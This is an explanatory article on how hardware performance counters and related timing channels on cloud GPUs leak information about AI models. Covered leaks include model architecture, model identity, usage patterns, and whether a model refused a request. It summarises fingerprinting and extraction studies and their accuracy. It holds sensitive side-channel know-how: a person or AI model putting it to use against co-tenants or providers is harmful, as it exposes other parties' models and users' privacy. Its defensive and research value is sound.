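# Performance counters as a side channel against AI services in the cloud

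## What are performance counters, and how can they leak another program's activity?

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts events inside a computer, such as the bytes a chip reads from memory. Chip makers put counters in processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and the links between them so that developers can find out why a program is slow. The counts depend on what the program does, so anyone who can read them learns something about it, even if the program belongs to somebody else. Security researchers call this a side channel, which is a way to learn secrets from a by-product of computation, such as timing or memory traffic, rather than from the data itself.

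Suppose a company trains a language model and rents a cloud GPU to run it. The company encrypts its customers' prompts and the answers, and keeps the model's size secret. An observer elsewhere on the machine cannot open the company's files and sees only two counts, bytes read from GPU memory and bytes written to it, updated several times a second. Both counts stay near zero until a request arrives. The read count then jumps, because the GPU has to fetch the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) again for each piece of text it produces, and it stays high until the answer is complete. The observer now knows when the request came and roughly how long the answer took. An observer who has already recorded the same counts for well-known models on the same type of GPU may also recognise which model this is.

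### Where counters sit and how software reads them

Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026) distinguish counts that are identical whenever the same code runs, such as completed instructions, from counts that vary, such as cache misses, in *HPCCFA*, a design for checking that protected programs run as intended. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and a miss occurs when the requested data isn't there and the request goes on to slower main memory. Each miss adds to the number of bytes read from main memory, which therefore varies too.

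A programming course at Aalto University gives an example of how a developer uses such a figure. One version of a GPU program read 60 GB from the GPU's memory. A revised version with a tidier access pattern read 127 GB, because the hit rate in the nearest cache had dropped from 96% to 56%, but it ran faster. A byte count therefore reflects how a program is written as well as what it computes, so an observer can see different traces (series of readings over time) from two implementations of the same model.

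A counter's location largely determines whose activity it covers. Inside a processor core, the operating system can keep a separate count for each program by saving the count whenever the core switches to another one. That doesn't work for the memory controller, the circuit through which all the cores reach main memory, or for PCIe, the bus that connects a GPU to the rest of the machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* lists these counts as not directly attributable to any running program.

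A GPU has its own memory and controllers, and a cache that all its compute units share. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, list GPU counters for memory reads and writes, cache traffic, instructions and the use of arithmetic units. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, found 14 more counters on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, with separate figures for data sent and data received.

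Software can read these counters at very different levels of detail. On a CPU, the operating system provides the counts, either for one process or for the whole system, and it can reserve the system-wide view for privileged users. On a GPU, a developer typically uses a profiler, which can report the bytes that each small unit of work moved. According to NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide*, the hardware cannot collect every metric in a single pass, so the profiler may run the same work again to get the rest. An observer can't make somebody else's program repeat its work, and so can collect only a few counters at a time.

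Data-centre operators use a coarser tool, NVIDIA's monitoring software DCGM. According to NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, DCGM takes one reading a second by default, and the shortest interval is 100 milliseconds. Each reading is an average over the interval, so a gigabyte sent across a link in one burst produces the same one-second reading as a gigabyte spread evenly over that second.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) says that GPUs expose their counters more openly than CPUs do, although production systems now usually block ordinary users from reading them.

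### Running a neural network on a rented GPU

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer combines numbers from earlier layers with its weights and passes the results on. To run a layer, software launches one or more kernels on the GPU. A kernel is one unit of work, such as a matrix multiplication, which the GPU splits into many threads and spreads over its compute units. Each layer has to wait for its inputs, so the order of the kernels and the memory traffic follow the structure of the network. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, while training means adjusting the weights over repeated passes through example data, which can keep many GPUs busy for weeks.

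Cloud customers mostly work inside virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, but several can run on one physical server. The provider's software layer, called the host, runs beneath them. It includes the hypervisor, the program that creates the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them.

How much GPU hardware two customers' programs share depends on how the provider or the customer divides up the GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, each workload gets a whole GPU. Microsoft tells Azure customers that this provides strong isolation but leaves a lot of hardware idle. Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs their kernels at the same time, and the programs share memory bandwidth and caches, according to NVIDIA's *Concepts* page on GPU partitioning. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance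 GPU (MIG) divides the hardware of one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, memory controllers, cache and share of the memory.

Microsoft generally advises against time-slicing and MPS for production work with strict service guarantees, and leaves customers to set up either one themselves on machines they already rent. Programs that share an undivided GPU this way therefore probably belong to one customer or to that customer's users. Unrelated customers are more likely to share a server, where they may share links and main memory even if each has a whole GPU.

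### How a count gives away someone else's work

Naghibijouybari and colleagues studied an observer who can read only their own program's counts. Their spy program ran on the same GPU as the victim, the program whose activity leaks. The spy launched hundreds of short kernels in a row, each of which used the caches and arithmetic units in a fixed way, and read its own counters after each kernel. Running alone, the spy would get much the same counts every time. When the victim's kernels ran alongside, they pushed the spy's data out of the cache, and the spy's count of cache misses went up. The slowdown or extra misses that one program causes another when both use the same hardware are called contention.

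The signal is coarse. Because thousands of threads are active at once, Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered it impractical to follow individual cache accesses, as attacks on CPUs do, and used overall statistics of the counts instead. The method also requires both programs to share hardware, so partitions with separate caches should remove much of the signal.

A program can measure contention without counters by timing its own memory accesses. Blocking the counters therefore removes one way of measuring contention but doesn't stop the contention itself.

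Some counters leak more directly because they add up everybody's traffic. NVLink has two families of counters, labelled "user" and "total", and NVIDIA had not documented the difference. Zhang and colleagues worked it out by experiment. A spy program continuously copied data from one GPU to another and recorded both kinds, while Blender, a 3D rendering program, drew five frames and sent data over the same link. Blender's traffic did not affect the user counters, but the total counters showed five distinct bursts, one for each frame. An observer can therefore read something close to the victim's actual traffic volume instead of inferring it from disturbances. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer versions of NVLink for later work. Any counter on a shared component will leak in the same way if it doesn't separate its users'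 activity.

The host needs neither trick, because it can read the counters of the hardware it manages while the victim is running. With an ordinary virtual machine, it has little need for counters, because it can read the customer's memory and copy the model directly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protection for virtual machines, lists reading that memory among the things a hypervisor can do without such protection.

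Counts from the host still matter, for two reasons. First, providers use them for everyday tasks such as load-balancing, accounting and detecting malicious activity (*TEEcorrelate*, 2025), so the data may exist even where nobody intends to spy. Second, the host can sometimes read counts even when it cannot read the memory itself. Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep a customer's data and code secret even from the host. In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues nevertheless used counter data to extract secrets from virtual machines protected by AMD's version of it. TU Graz, where part of the team works, reports 228 visible counters whose values could allow conclusions about the data in such machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that AMD has since introduced a feature that virtualises the counters.

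### Three observers

What an observer can learn depends on where they stand.

| Observer | What they can read | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant on the same device | Their own counts, which the victim's work disturbs; totals for any link both programs use | A program that runs alongside the victim's, and a driver that opens the counters to ordinary users |
| Neighbour in another virtual machine | Totals for a link that physically joins their GPU to the victim's | A GPU on the same server, and a driver in their own virtual machine that opens the counters |
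| Provider | Counts for the processors, links and GPUs that its software manages, matched to a customer | Administrator rights on the host, which it already has |

Surprisingly, activity can leak to a neighbouring virtual machine even when each machine has its own GPU and the two never exchange data. Zhang and colleagues found measurable leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud through an NVLink connection that joined their GPUs, although neither customer was using it to reach the other. Isolation prevented the observer from creating contention on the link, but the counters still leaked information.

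The provider's advantage is mostly in knowing which workload it is measuring. A co-tenant who sees a burst of traffic has to guess whose it is, but monitoring platforms label the metrics for the operator. NVIDIA's Run:ai, for example, sorts memory, PCIe and NVLink metrics by GPU, workload and server, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. The provider's weakness is the slow sampling described above, at least when it relies on routine telemetry (the measurements an operator collects continuously from its machines).

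### What the owner of a model stands to lose

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, sort the targets of side-channel attacks on neural networks into architecture, parameters (mainly the weights) and inputs. Performance counters put some of these at much greater risk than others.

The model's architecture is the most exposed. It includes the number, type and size of the layers and the connections between them. A competitor who learns it can skip some of the experiments that led to the design. An attacker can use it to build a similar model and look for inputs that fool both. Many services run a publicly available model, and the leak may simply reveal which one. Anyone who knows that can download the same model and search for its weaknesses without sending the service any suspicious requests.

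*PAGE404* (2026) indicates how feasible this kind of identification is on current hardware. Its classifier was trained on traces of 20 language models on one provider's machine, then identified the correct model 72% of the time on another provider's machine, compared with 5% for random guessing. The traces came from how the hardware moves memory pages between CPU and GPU, not from performance counters, so the result shows what an attacker could learn but doesn't measure how well counters would reveal it.

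An observer may also learn an owner's usage patterns. Busy hours and request volumes are commercially sensitive, and the timing of single requests can affect users' privacy too. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, put observer and victim on separate GPUs in one server and timed the observer's own reads from main memory. These reads slowed down while the victim's language model was generating text. The researchers used the length of each slowdown to rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). For models that refuse briefly and answer at length, they could also infer something about what a user asked by detecting whether the model had refused the request (a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where 0.5 is guessing).

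The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim processes, and a production serving system that moved its data in short bursts produced too little signal. Song and colleagues used only a clock, with the hardware counters disabled.

Theft of the weights would be much worse. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the weights are most of what that money buys. Byte counts are poorly suited to stealing them, because moving a two-byte weight adds two bytes to the count whatever the weight's value, unless the system compresses data or skips zeros.

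Weights are hard to recover even through side channels that depend on their values. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that infer weights from a chip's power consumption. In simulation, fewer than ten noise-free measurements were enough to recover a key of the AES cipher, but 200,000 were too few to rebuild even a working approximation of ResNet-18, a small image classifier by today's standards. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements. Recovering a full set of exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

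The text of a prompt is protected for much the same reason. Gast and colleagues recovered secrets from CPU programs that take different paths through their code depending on the secret, and the counts differ with the path. A typical neural network runs nearly the same kernels whatever words the prompt contains. The amount of work it does changes with the number of words in the prompt and the length of the answer.

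## What do a neural network's read and write volumes look like?

The shapes of a network's layers largely determine how many bytes it reads and writes, so anyone who knows the shapes can predict the volumes with simple arithmetic. An observer tries to infer the shapes from the volumes.

This idealised arithmetic assumes that each layer runs as a single kernel, reads its inputs and weights from memory once, and writes its output once. In the first examples, every value takes four bytes (32 bits) and the network handles one input at a time (a batch size of 1).

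### Five common layers

Image-recognition networks rely heavily on convolutions. A convolution slides small filters across an image, or across the output of an earlier layer, and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, a layer might receive a grid of 56×56 positions with 64 numbers (channels) at each, and produce a grid of the same shape. Its input contains 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 values, which take up 802,816 bytes at 4 bytes each. Its 64 filters each cover 3×3 positions across all 64 channels, so they contain 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, or 147,456 bytes. The layer therefore reads 950,272 bytes and writes 802,816, a ratio of about 1.18.

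| Layer | Bytes read | Bytes written | Reads ÷ writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution, 56×56×64 to 56×56×64 | 950,272 | 802,816 | about 1.18 |
| Activation on the same grid | 802,816 | 802,816 | 1 |
| 2×2 pooling of the same grid | 802,816 | 200,704 | 4 |
| Addition in a skip connection | 1,605,632 | 802,816 | 2 |
| Fully connected, 4,096 to 4,096 | 67,125,248 | 16,384 | about 4,097 |

The convolution's ratio is slightly above 1 because the layer uses the same few weights at all 3,136 positions. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, uses each weight once. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has 67 MB of weights, while its input and output are 16 KB each, so weights make up nearly all of its traffic.

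The other three layers have no weights, so their ratios are just the number of inputs divided by the number of outputs. An activation layer applies a function to each value separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Pooling shrinks the grid by keeping one value, often the largest, from each block of four. A skip connection carries an earlier layer's output past the next few layers and adds it to their output, so the addition reads two grids and writes one. A ratio of 2 therefore suggests that the network has a branch, but doesn't show where the branch began.

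The ratio of reads to writes alone identifies a layer only loosely. For example, normalisation layers, which rescale values, read about as much as they write, just as activation layers do. Combining the volumes of neighbouring layers works better. An activation layer that reads 802,816 bytes could be handling a 56×56 grid with 64 channels, a 28×28 grid with 256 or a 112×112 grid with 16. Suppose the convolution before it reads 147,456 bytes more than it writes, which corresponds to 36,864 weights. If the convolution has as many output channels as input channels and a square filter with an odd width, as is common, it must have either 3×3 filters and 64 channels or 1×1 filters and 192 channels. The grid's 200,704 values don't divide evenly by 192, so only the 56×56 grid with 64 channels fits.

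Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSniffer*, used activation layers as a reference in much this way. To imitate an attacker with a probe on the memory bus, they read each kernel's volumes from performance counters on an NVIDIA K40, a 2013 GPU. When they identified each kernel only from its own features, mainly its running time and volumes, they got about 30% of kernels wrong, and more than half in deeper networks. They therefore also used the order in which layers usually appear.

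Batch size changes the ratios too. A network that processes 32 images together needs to read 32 inputs but only one copy of the weights. In the idealised arithmetic, the convolution's ratio falls from 1.18 to 1.006 and the fully connected layer's from 4,097 to 129. An observer who doesn't know the batch size can easily mistake a large batch for a larger layer.

### A language model with 70 billion weights

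A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a single user, each step is much like running a long stack of fully connected layers. A model with 70 billion 16-bit (two-byte) weights has to read about 140 GB to produce one token.

It also reads its key-value cache. To avoid processing the whole text again at every step, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works this out for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer has eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), and each head stores 128 keys and 128 values per token:

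2 (keys and values) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

One decoding step, which produces one token, adds 327,680 bytes to the cache but reads the entries for all the earlier tokens. Reads therefore grow with the length of the context, which is all the text so far. Serving software usually handles several conversations in one batch. Each read of the weights serves the whole batch, but every conversation has its own cache.

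| Context per conversation | Read per step, one conversation | Read per step, 32 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 140.3 GB | 150.5 GB |
| 32,000 tokens | 150.5 GB | 476 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | 182 GB | 1,482 GB |

One long conversation can thus produce the same read volume as 32 short ones. For a single conversation, the weights make up most of the read volume until the context reaches about 427,000 tokens, by Singh's calculation. In a batch of 32, the caches together exceed the weights once each conversation reaches about 13,400 tokens. A model this large often runs on several GPUs. Each GPU then reads only its share, and the GPUs also exchange data over their links.

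Singh's figures are calculations, but measurements on smaller models agree closely with the same arithmetic. In *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026) tested a chip for desktop AI machines whose GPU and CPU share one memory. Their monitoring program ran separately from the language-model server and read counters for the whole GPU every 10 milliseconds. For Mistral 7B with a short prompt, they expected 13.25 GiB of reads per token and measured 13.26 (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). With a prompt of 1,510 tokens, which made the cache larger, they expected 13.45 GiB and measured 13.47. For Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, they expected 7.49 GiB and measured 7.52.

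*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which models energy use, treats reading all the weights at every step as an upper bound, because on-chip caching and other optimisations reduce the amount read. On the GB10 the reduction was negligible, presumably because the weights are much larger than the GPU's cache.

Bytes per token would be a useful clue to a model's size, but an observer can't read that figure directly. Panigrahy and colleagues knew how many tokens their server had produced, but someone who sees only the counters gets bytes per second. During decoding, that rate is often close to the hardware's limit whatever the model. Mistral 7B, for example, moved 226 GB per second, or 83% of the bandwidth NVIDIA specifies for the chip. To convert this rate to bytes per token, the observer also needs to know how many tokens the model generates per second. They could learn that from how quickly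 words arrive if they are a customer of the service, or from counter readings frequent enough to separate one decoding step from the next.

### A request over time

Before generating any output, a model processes the prompt. It handles many prompt tokens at once and uses each weight for all of them, so it reads relatively little for the amount of computation it does. Panigrahy and colleagues recorded this phase for the 1,510-token prompt. It lasted 0.40 seconds, and the GPU read 38.2 GiB, or about 2.9 passes over the weights, and wrote 7.9 GiB. They think the server split the prompt into chunks and read the weights again for each one. They attribute the writes mostly to the key-value cache and intermediate results, but the cache for this prompt is only about 0.2 GiB, so nearly all of the rest must be intermediate results.

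During decoding, the combined rate of reads and writes rose from 125 to 226 GB per second, but writes almost stopped. At 15.5 tokens per second, the 200-token answer took about 13 seconds. An observer would see a short block with many writes, then a long plateau made up almost entirely of reads, then a return to the idle level. That level isn't quite zero because the server and other software keep moving some data between requests.

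The same contrast appears on data-centre hardware. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) profiled Llama-3-8B on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's weights, memory bandwidth use was 62% higher during decoding than during prompt processing.

The length of each phase reveals something about the request. Wang and colleagues found that prompt-processing time grows almost linearly with the number of new tokens, at about 0.03 milliseconds per token for Qwen2.5-7B. A 4,000-token prompt would add about 0.12 seconds. Many servers keep the cache entries for text that recurs at the start of prompts, such as standing instructions, and don't process it again. The length of the first phase then indicates only how much of the prompt was new.

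An observer can estimate the length of an answer from the duration of the plateau, after calibrating against answers of known length. In the timing attack by Song and colleagues, closely spaced requests could run together or split in the wrong places. *PAGE404* also reports that running time grows linearly with the number of tokens, and its method for estimating prompt and answer lengths assumes that the server handles one request at a time.

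On a busy service, new requests join the batch while others are finishing, so memory traffic may stay at a plateau for hours, and the observer learns about overall demand rather than single requests. For a model that reads all its weights at every step, the read rate is a poor measure of that demand because it is already near its ceiling with one user. Writes should be more informative because each generated token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache in the 70-billion-weight example, plus its own intermediate results, however many conversations share the step. Quiet nights and sudden peaks are even easier to recognise, and an observer can do so without knowing anything about the model.

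### Why measured volumes differ from the arithmetic

The counters can be very accurate. When Panigrahy and colleagues moved known amounts of data, the counters' readings were within 0.28% of the true volume. The larger errors come from assuming that each layer runs as one kernel and that all its data travels to and from memory once.

Caches break the second assumption, especially for small layers. When Panigrahy and colleagues had a program repeatedly read 16 MiB of data that fitted in the GPU's cache, the counters registered only 0.12% of the bytes read. The grid in the convolution example is about 20 times smaller than that, so on a current GPU the next layer would probably read its whole input from the cache and add almost nothing to the read count. On the old K40, by contrast, Hu and colleagues found that activation layers missed the cache more than 98% of the time. Their method for estimating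 layer sizes depends on that miss rate, which may not hold for small batches on GPUs with larger caches.

Software can also fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel to keep intermediate results on the chip. If it fuses the example convolution with the activation that follows, the combined kernel reads 950,272 bytes and writes 802,816, the same as the convolution alone, and the activation disappears from the trace. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation*, Aflalo, Finder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a layer that filters an image at several scales. At one input size, their fused version moved 2.5 to 2.7 times fewer bytes than the standard version, although both compute the same function. According to *PackInfer* (2026), the FlashAttention kernels widely used in language models keep the intermediate results of attention, the step that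 relates each token to the others, in fast on-chip memory.

The memory traffic of a convolution is particularly hard to interpret because software can compute a convolution in several ways. One method, im2col, copies every 3×3 window of the input into a large matrix, so that the convolution becomes a matrix multiplication. In the example layer, this matrix is nine times the size of the input. If the software writes it to memory and reads it back, total traffic rises from 1.75 MB to about 16 MB and the ratio of reads to writes drops from 1.18 to 1.02. Other methods transform the data first, which creates intermediate results of different sizes.

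Fu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Enabling Memory-efficient Im2win Convolution with Multi-precision Support* that NVIDIA's library chooses a method while the program runs, and that its choice may differ from one run to the next. They tested nearly the same layer as in the table, but without padding at the edges, which shrinks the output to 54×54. On the GPU's general-purpose units, the library's fastest method was based on Fourier transforms, but a different method was fastest on the specialised matrix units. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), an earlier version of the *DeepSniffer* work, Hu and colleagues counted seven possible implementations and found that a single convolution could turn into more than ten kernels. One model can also mix methods. In *EZClone* (2023), O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu profiled ten runs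 of the image classifier GoogleNet and recorded 370 launches of one type of convolution kernel and 190 of another.

Aflalo and colleagues show how far such choices can move the volumes from the ideal. The standard version of their layer stayed within 4% of the predicted traffic for one input size but exceeded the prediction by up to 39% for another, because the library had picked a different kernel for one operation. That kernel should have read and written about the same amount, but it wrote more than 12 times as much as it read because it kept adding to an output too large for the cache.

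Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, makes a large model look like a smaller one. With 4-bit weights, the 70-billion-weight model reads about 35 GB per step, as much as a 16-bit model with 17.5 billion weights. Operators can quantise the key-value cache separately. By Singh's figures, a 4-bit cache for 128,000 tokens takes 10.5 GB instead of 42 GB, so the ratio of weight reads to cache reads doesn't reliably indicate the architecture either.

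Mixture-of-experts models add another complication. Much of such a model consists of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A step reads every expert that at least one token in the batch needs. If a layer has *m* experts, each token uses *k* of them and the choices are random, a batch of *B* tokens needs on average

*m* × [1 − (1 − *k*/*m*)^*B*]

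different experts. Both *Inference economics of language models* (2025) and Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, use this formula. Park and colleagues compared it with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses 8 of 256 experts per token and has 60 GiB of expert weights. A single token needs about 3% of them, or roughly 2 GiB. For a batch of 64 the formula gives 87%, but the measured share was about 75%, because real text uses some experts more than others. *XShare* (2026) reports 95% at the same batch size, so the curve evidently varies between models and workloads.

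With a mixture-of-experts model, the total read per step tells an observer less about the model's full size but more about the number of simultaneous users. The volume of weights read rises steeply with that number, whereas a model without experts reads the same weights however many users share the step. The volume may also depend slightly on what users write, since a batch of similar texts probably needs fewer different experts than a varied one.

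Most observers can't take readings often enough to see individual layers. NVIDIA's B200 GPU can read 8 TB per second from its memory, so reading 140 GB of weights would take at least 17.5 milliseconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds for each of the 80 layers. Real steps take longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared several GPUs serving one user at a time and found that the H100, a fast data-centre GPU, achieved the lowest fraction of its peak bandwidth. Even so, one reading at DCGM's shortest interval of 100 milliseconds would average over several tokens and hundreds of layers. Even on the much slower GB10, each 10-millisecond reading covered about five of Mistral 7B's 32 layers. The ratios in the first table are therefore useful mainly to someone who can get a separate reading for each kernel. Slower readings still show when a model is running and for how long.

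## Can counters show which AI model or service is running?

In laboratory tests, counters can often show which AI model or service is running. Classifiers have picked the right model from lists of up to 36 candidates more than 90% of the time, although the best results come from profilers and other sources that reveal more than byte counts do. Accuracy drops, sometimes steeply, when the test machine differs from the training machine or when another program runs at the same time. Conditions in the experiments so far are also far from those of a busy commercial service.

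### How fingerprinting works

An observer can recognise a known program or model by comparing its trace of counter readings with earlier recordings, a method researchers call fingerprinting. To make those recordings, the observer runs each candidate on hardware they control, usually several times because the readings vary a little from run to run.

A trace can hold thousands of readings, and slower runs produce longer traces, so traces are awkward to compare point by point. In one of their attacks, Naghibijouybari and colleagues first tried stretching traces in time until they lined up, but this was slow. They got better accuracy by reducing each trace to a few dozen statistics. They used the minimum, maximum, mean, slope, standard deviation, skew (whether the readings lean towards the low or the high end) and kurtosis (how much extreme readings dominate). They calculated many of these separately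 for different parts of each trace, which preserved some information about the order of events.

Each run is now a short row of numbers labelled with a model's name, and a classifier learns to predict the name from the numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the few recorded runs whose numbers are closest to those of the new run and picks the most common name among them. A random forest builds many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the average write volume exceeds some threshold, and picks the name that the most trees predict. To identify an unknown model, the observer records a trace, calculates the same statistics and runs the classifier on them.

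To measure accuracy, researchers usually hold back some of their recorded runs and test whether the classifier can identify the model or service behind each one. These runs typically come from the same machine and software as the training data, so the measured accuracy is close to a best case.

### Closed and open worlds

A basic classifier assigns every trace to a model on its list. In a closed-world test, every trace comes from a listed model, so the classifier only has to find the closest match. In an open world, the trace may come from a model that the observer has never recorded, or from another program such as a video encoder or a weather simulation, so the classifier also needs a way to reject traces that match nothing on the list. The usual approach is to require a minimum degree of similarity, but raising that minimum to reduce false alarms also makes the classifier miss more real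 matches.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong when the target is rare. Suppose an observer is looking for one model that accounts for 1% of a platform's workloads, using a classifier that recognises 94% of that model's runs and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 10,000 workloads, it correctly flags 94 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other workloads, only 16% of its alarms are correct. A closed-world accuracy of 94% doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on unlisted programs, because the test contained none.

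A closed list can still be realistic. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to use the best published architectures instead of designing their own, which keeps the list of candidates manageable. This argument is plausible for services built on downloadable models but weaker for the leading commercial language models, because an outsider can't run them privately to record a reference trace.

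### From one small network to 36 image classifiers

Naghibijouybari and colleagues started this line of work on GPUs in 2018. They tried to find out how many neurons, from 64 to 65,536, were in the input layer of a neural network that a small victim program was training. Their spy program ran on the same desktop GPU and recorded its own counters, which the victim's activity disturbed. With 10 runs for each size, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 86.6%. (The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.) The counts of GPU memory writes and read requests were among the most informative features.

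This is consistent with the read and write volumes, since a larger input layer has more weights to move. But every candidate was the same program at a different size, so the experiment is better evidence that counters leak a network's dimensions than that they can tell one model from another. The same researchers also used counters to distinguish many more candidates, identifying which of 200 popular websites a browser was displaying with 93% precision (the share of identifications that were correct).

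O'Brien Weiss and colleagues then identified whole architectures with a method called EZClone. Their candidates were all 36 image classifiers then in the library of PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. They collected 50 profiles of each classifier on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000. Each profile covered a whole run of ten images and listed how often each type of kernel ran and how long it took, but not the order in which the kernels ran. A random forest identified the correct architecture for every test profile, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

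Just three figures from the profile were enough: the total time in a comparison kernel, the average time of a normalisation kernel and the total time in a convolution kernel. Leaving out the kernels that manage memory made almost no difference. EZClone's success therefore depends on a profiler that reports kernels by name and duration, and is little evidence of what an observer could learn from read and write volumes alone. In a test more relevant to routine monitoring, the researchers used only clock speeds, temperature and power, and the random forest still got 60% right.

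The classifier also worked when its training profiles came from models trained on one set of images and its test profiles came from models trained on another. It evidently relied on the architecture rather than the weights. A fine-tuned model (one that a company has trained further for its own purposes) has layers of the same shapes as the original, so an observer should not expect to tell the two apart.

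O'Brien Weiss and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a copy of the victim's program that can be run but not inspected, and runs it on an otherwise idle GPU, usually with administrator rights. A customer who has licensed a model and wants to know what is inside it would fit this description. Such a customer has a much easier task than a cloud tenant spying on another tenant on the same hardware.

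Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, gave their observer far less to work with. They used the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share 4 GB of memory, and a monitoring tool that any user can run. The tool reported processor load, GPU load and the amount of memory in use about every 1.6 milliseconds. Their classifier used eight-second stretches of these readings to assign models to one of eight families with 99% accuracy. With memory use alone, its accuracy was at least 98%.

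These figures are ordinary system statistics, and "memory in use" means the amount of data a program holds, not the amount it moves. The study is useful mainly because it shows how little information an observer needs when a device runs one program at a time. It also tested whether knowing a model's family helps an attacker. Images designed to mislead a DenseNet classifier cut its accuracy from 83% to 51% when the attacker prepared them with models from a different family, and to 28% with models from the same family.

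### Language models, and counters that leak without being read

The strongest recent result on language models comes from *PAGE404*, in which the observer and the victim used separate partitions of one NVIDIA GH200, a module that combines a CPU with a data-centre GPU. The researchers recorded 100 traces of 48 seconds for each of 20 language models. Their best classifier identified the model with 94% accuracy.

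The mechanism involves counters, although the observer never read a performance counter. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the hardware alerts NVIDIA's driver, which moves the data to the GPU's own memory. All partitions share that driver, so a victim's calls to it delay the moves of the observer's data, and the observer can time the delays.

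A second attack in *PAGE404* used the counters more directly. The hardware has only 256 counters, which the partitions also share. When a victim reads enough of the CPU's memory, its regions take over counters that were tracking the observer's regions. The observer's count is lost, so the expected move doesn't happen. By watching for missing moves, the researchers distinguished ten GPU programs with 94% accuracy, provided the programs kept their data in the CPU's memory. A shared counter can therefore leak information even if nobody has permission to read it, as long as the hardware acts on its value.

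NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared link. They seem to be right about the mechanism, since most of the delay arises in the driver. The attack's practical importance depends on whether providers rent partitions of one GH200 to unrelated customers, which the experiment doesn't address.

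### How accuracy falls when conditions change

High accuracy on held-back runs doesn't guarantee much elsewhere.

| Experiment | Candidates | Accuracy under training conditions | Accuracy after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues | 36 image classifiers | 100% | 72–75% on a different GPU model, with the best classifier |
| Patwari and colleagues | 8 families of image classifiers | 99% | 87.2% on unseen variants; 16.9–86.4% with a background program |
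| *PAGE404* | 20 language models | 94% | 72% on another provider's machine |

The EZClone figures somewhat overstate the attacker's likely success. The random forest was perfectly accurate when trained and tested on the same GPU, but its accuracy fell to 42% and 44% when the researchers trained it on one GPU and tested it on the other. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, reached 72% and 75%, but an attacker would have to know in advance which method transfers best. Naive Bayes still identified the right model family 97% of the time, which may be all an attacker needs.

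An observer can avoid much of this loss by renting the same type of GPU from the same provider and recording new reference traces there, which takes little time. One EZClone profile took about 45 seconds, and one profile per model was enough for most of the classifiers, so profiling all 36 models took less than half an hour.

Other programs are harder to deal with because the observer doesn't control them. Patwari and colleagues ran an encryption program alongside the victim. When it worked on 10 MB of data at a time, accuracy on the known models fell from 99% to 86.4%. Accuracy was 42.6% at 50 MB and 16.9% at 100 MB, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight families. They consider the 100 MB case unlikely on a small device, since the encryption would also slow the victim down, but running several memory-intensive programs at once is normal on a cloud server. A classifier trained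 with such noise might do better, but the researchers tested only one trained without it.

Of these studies, their test on unseen variants comes closest to an open-world test. They trained the classifier on some members of a family, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and tested it on others, such as ResNet-34. It assigned 87.2% of the runs to the correct family. However, every test model belonged to a family on the list, so the correct answer was always among the classifier's options.

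### What the counts reveal about a request

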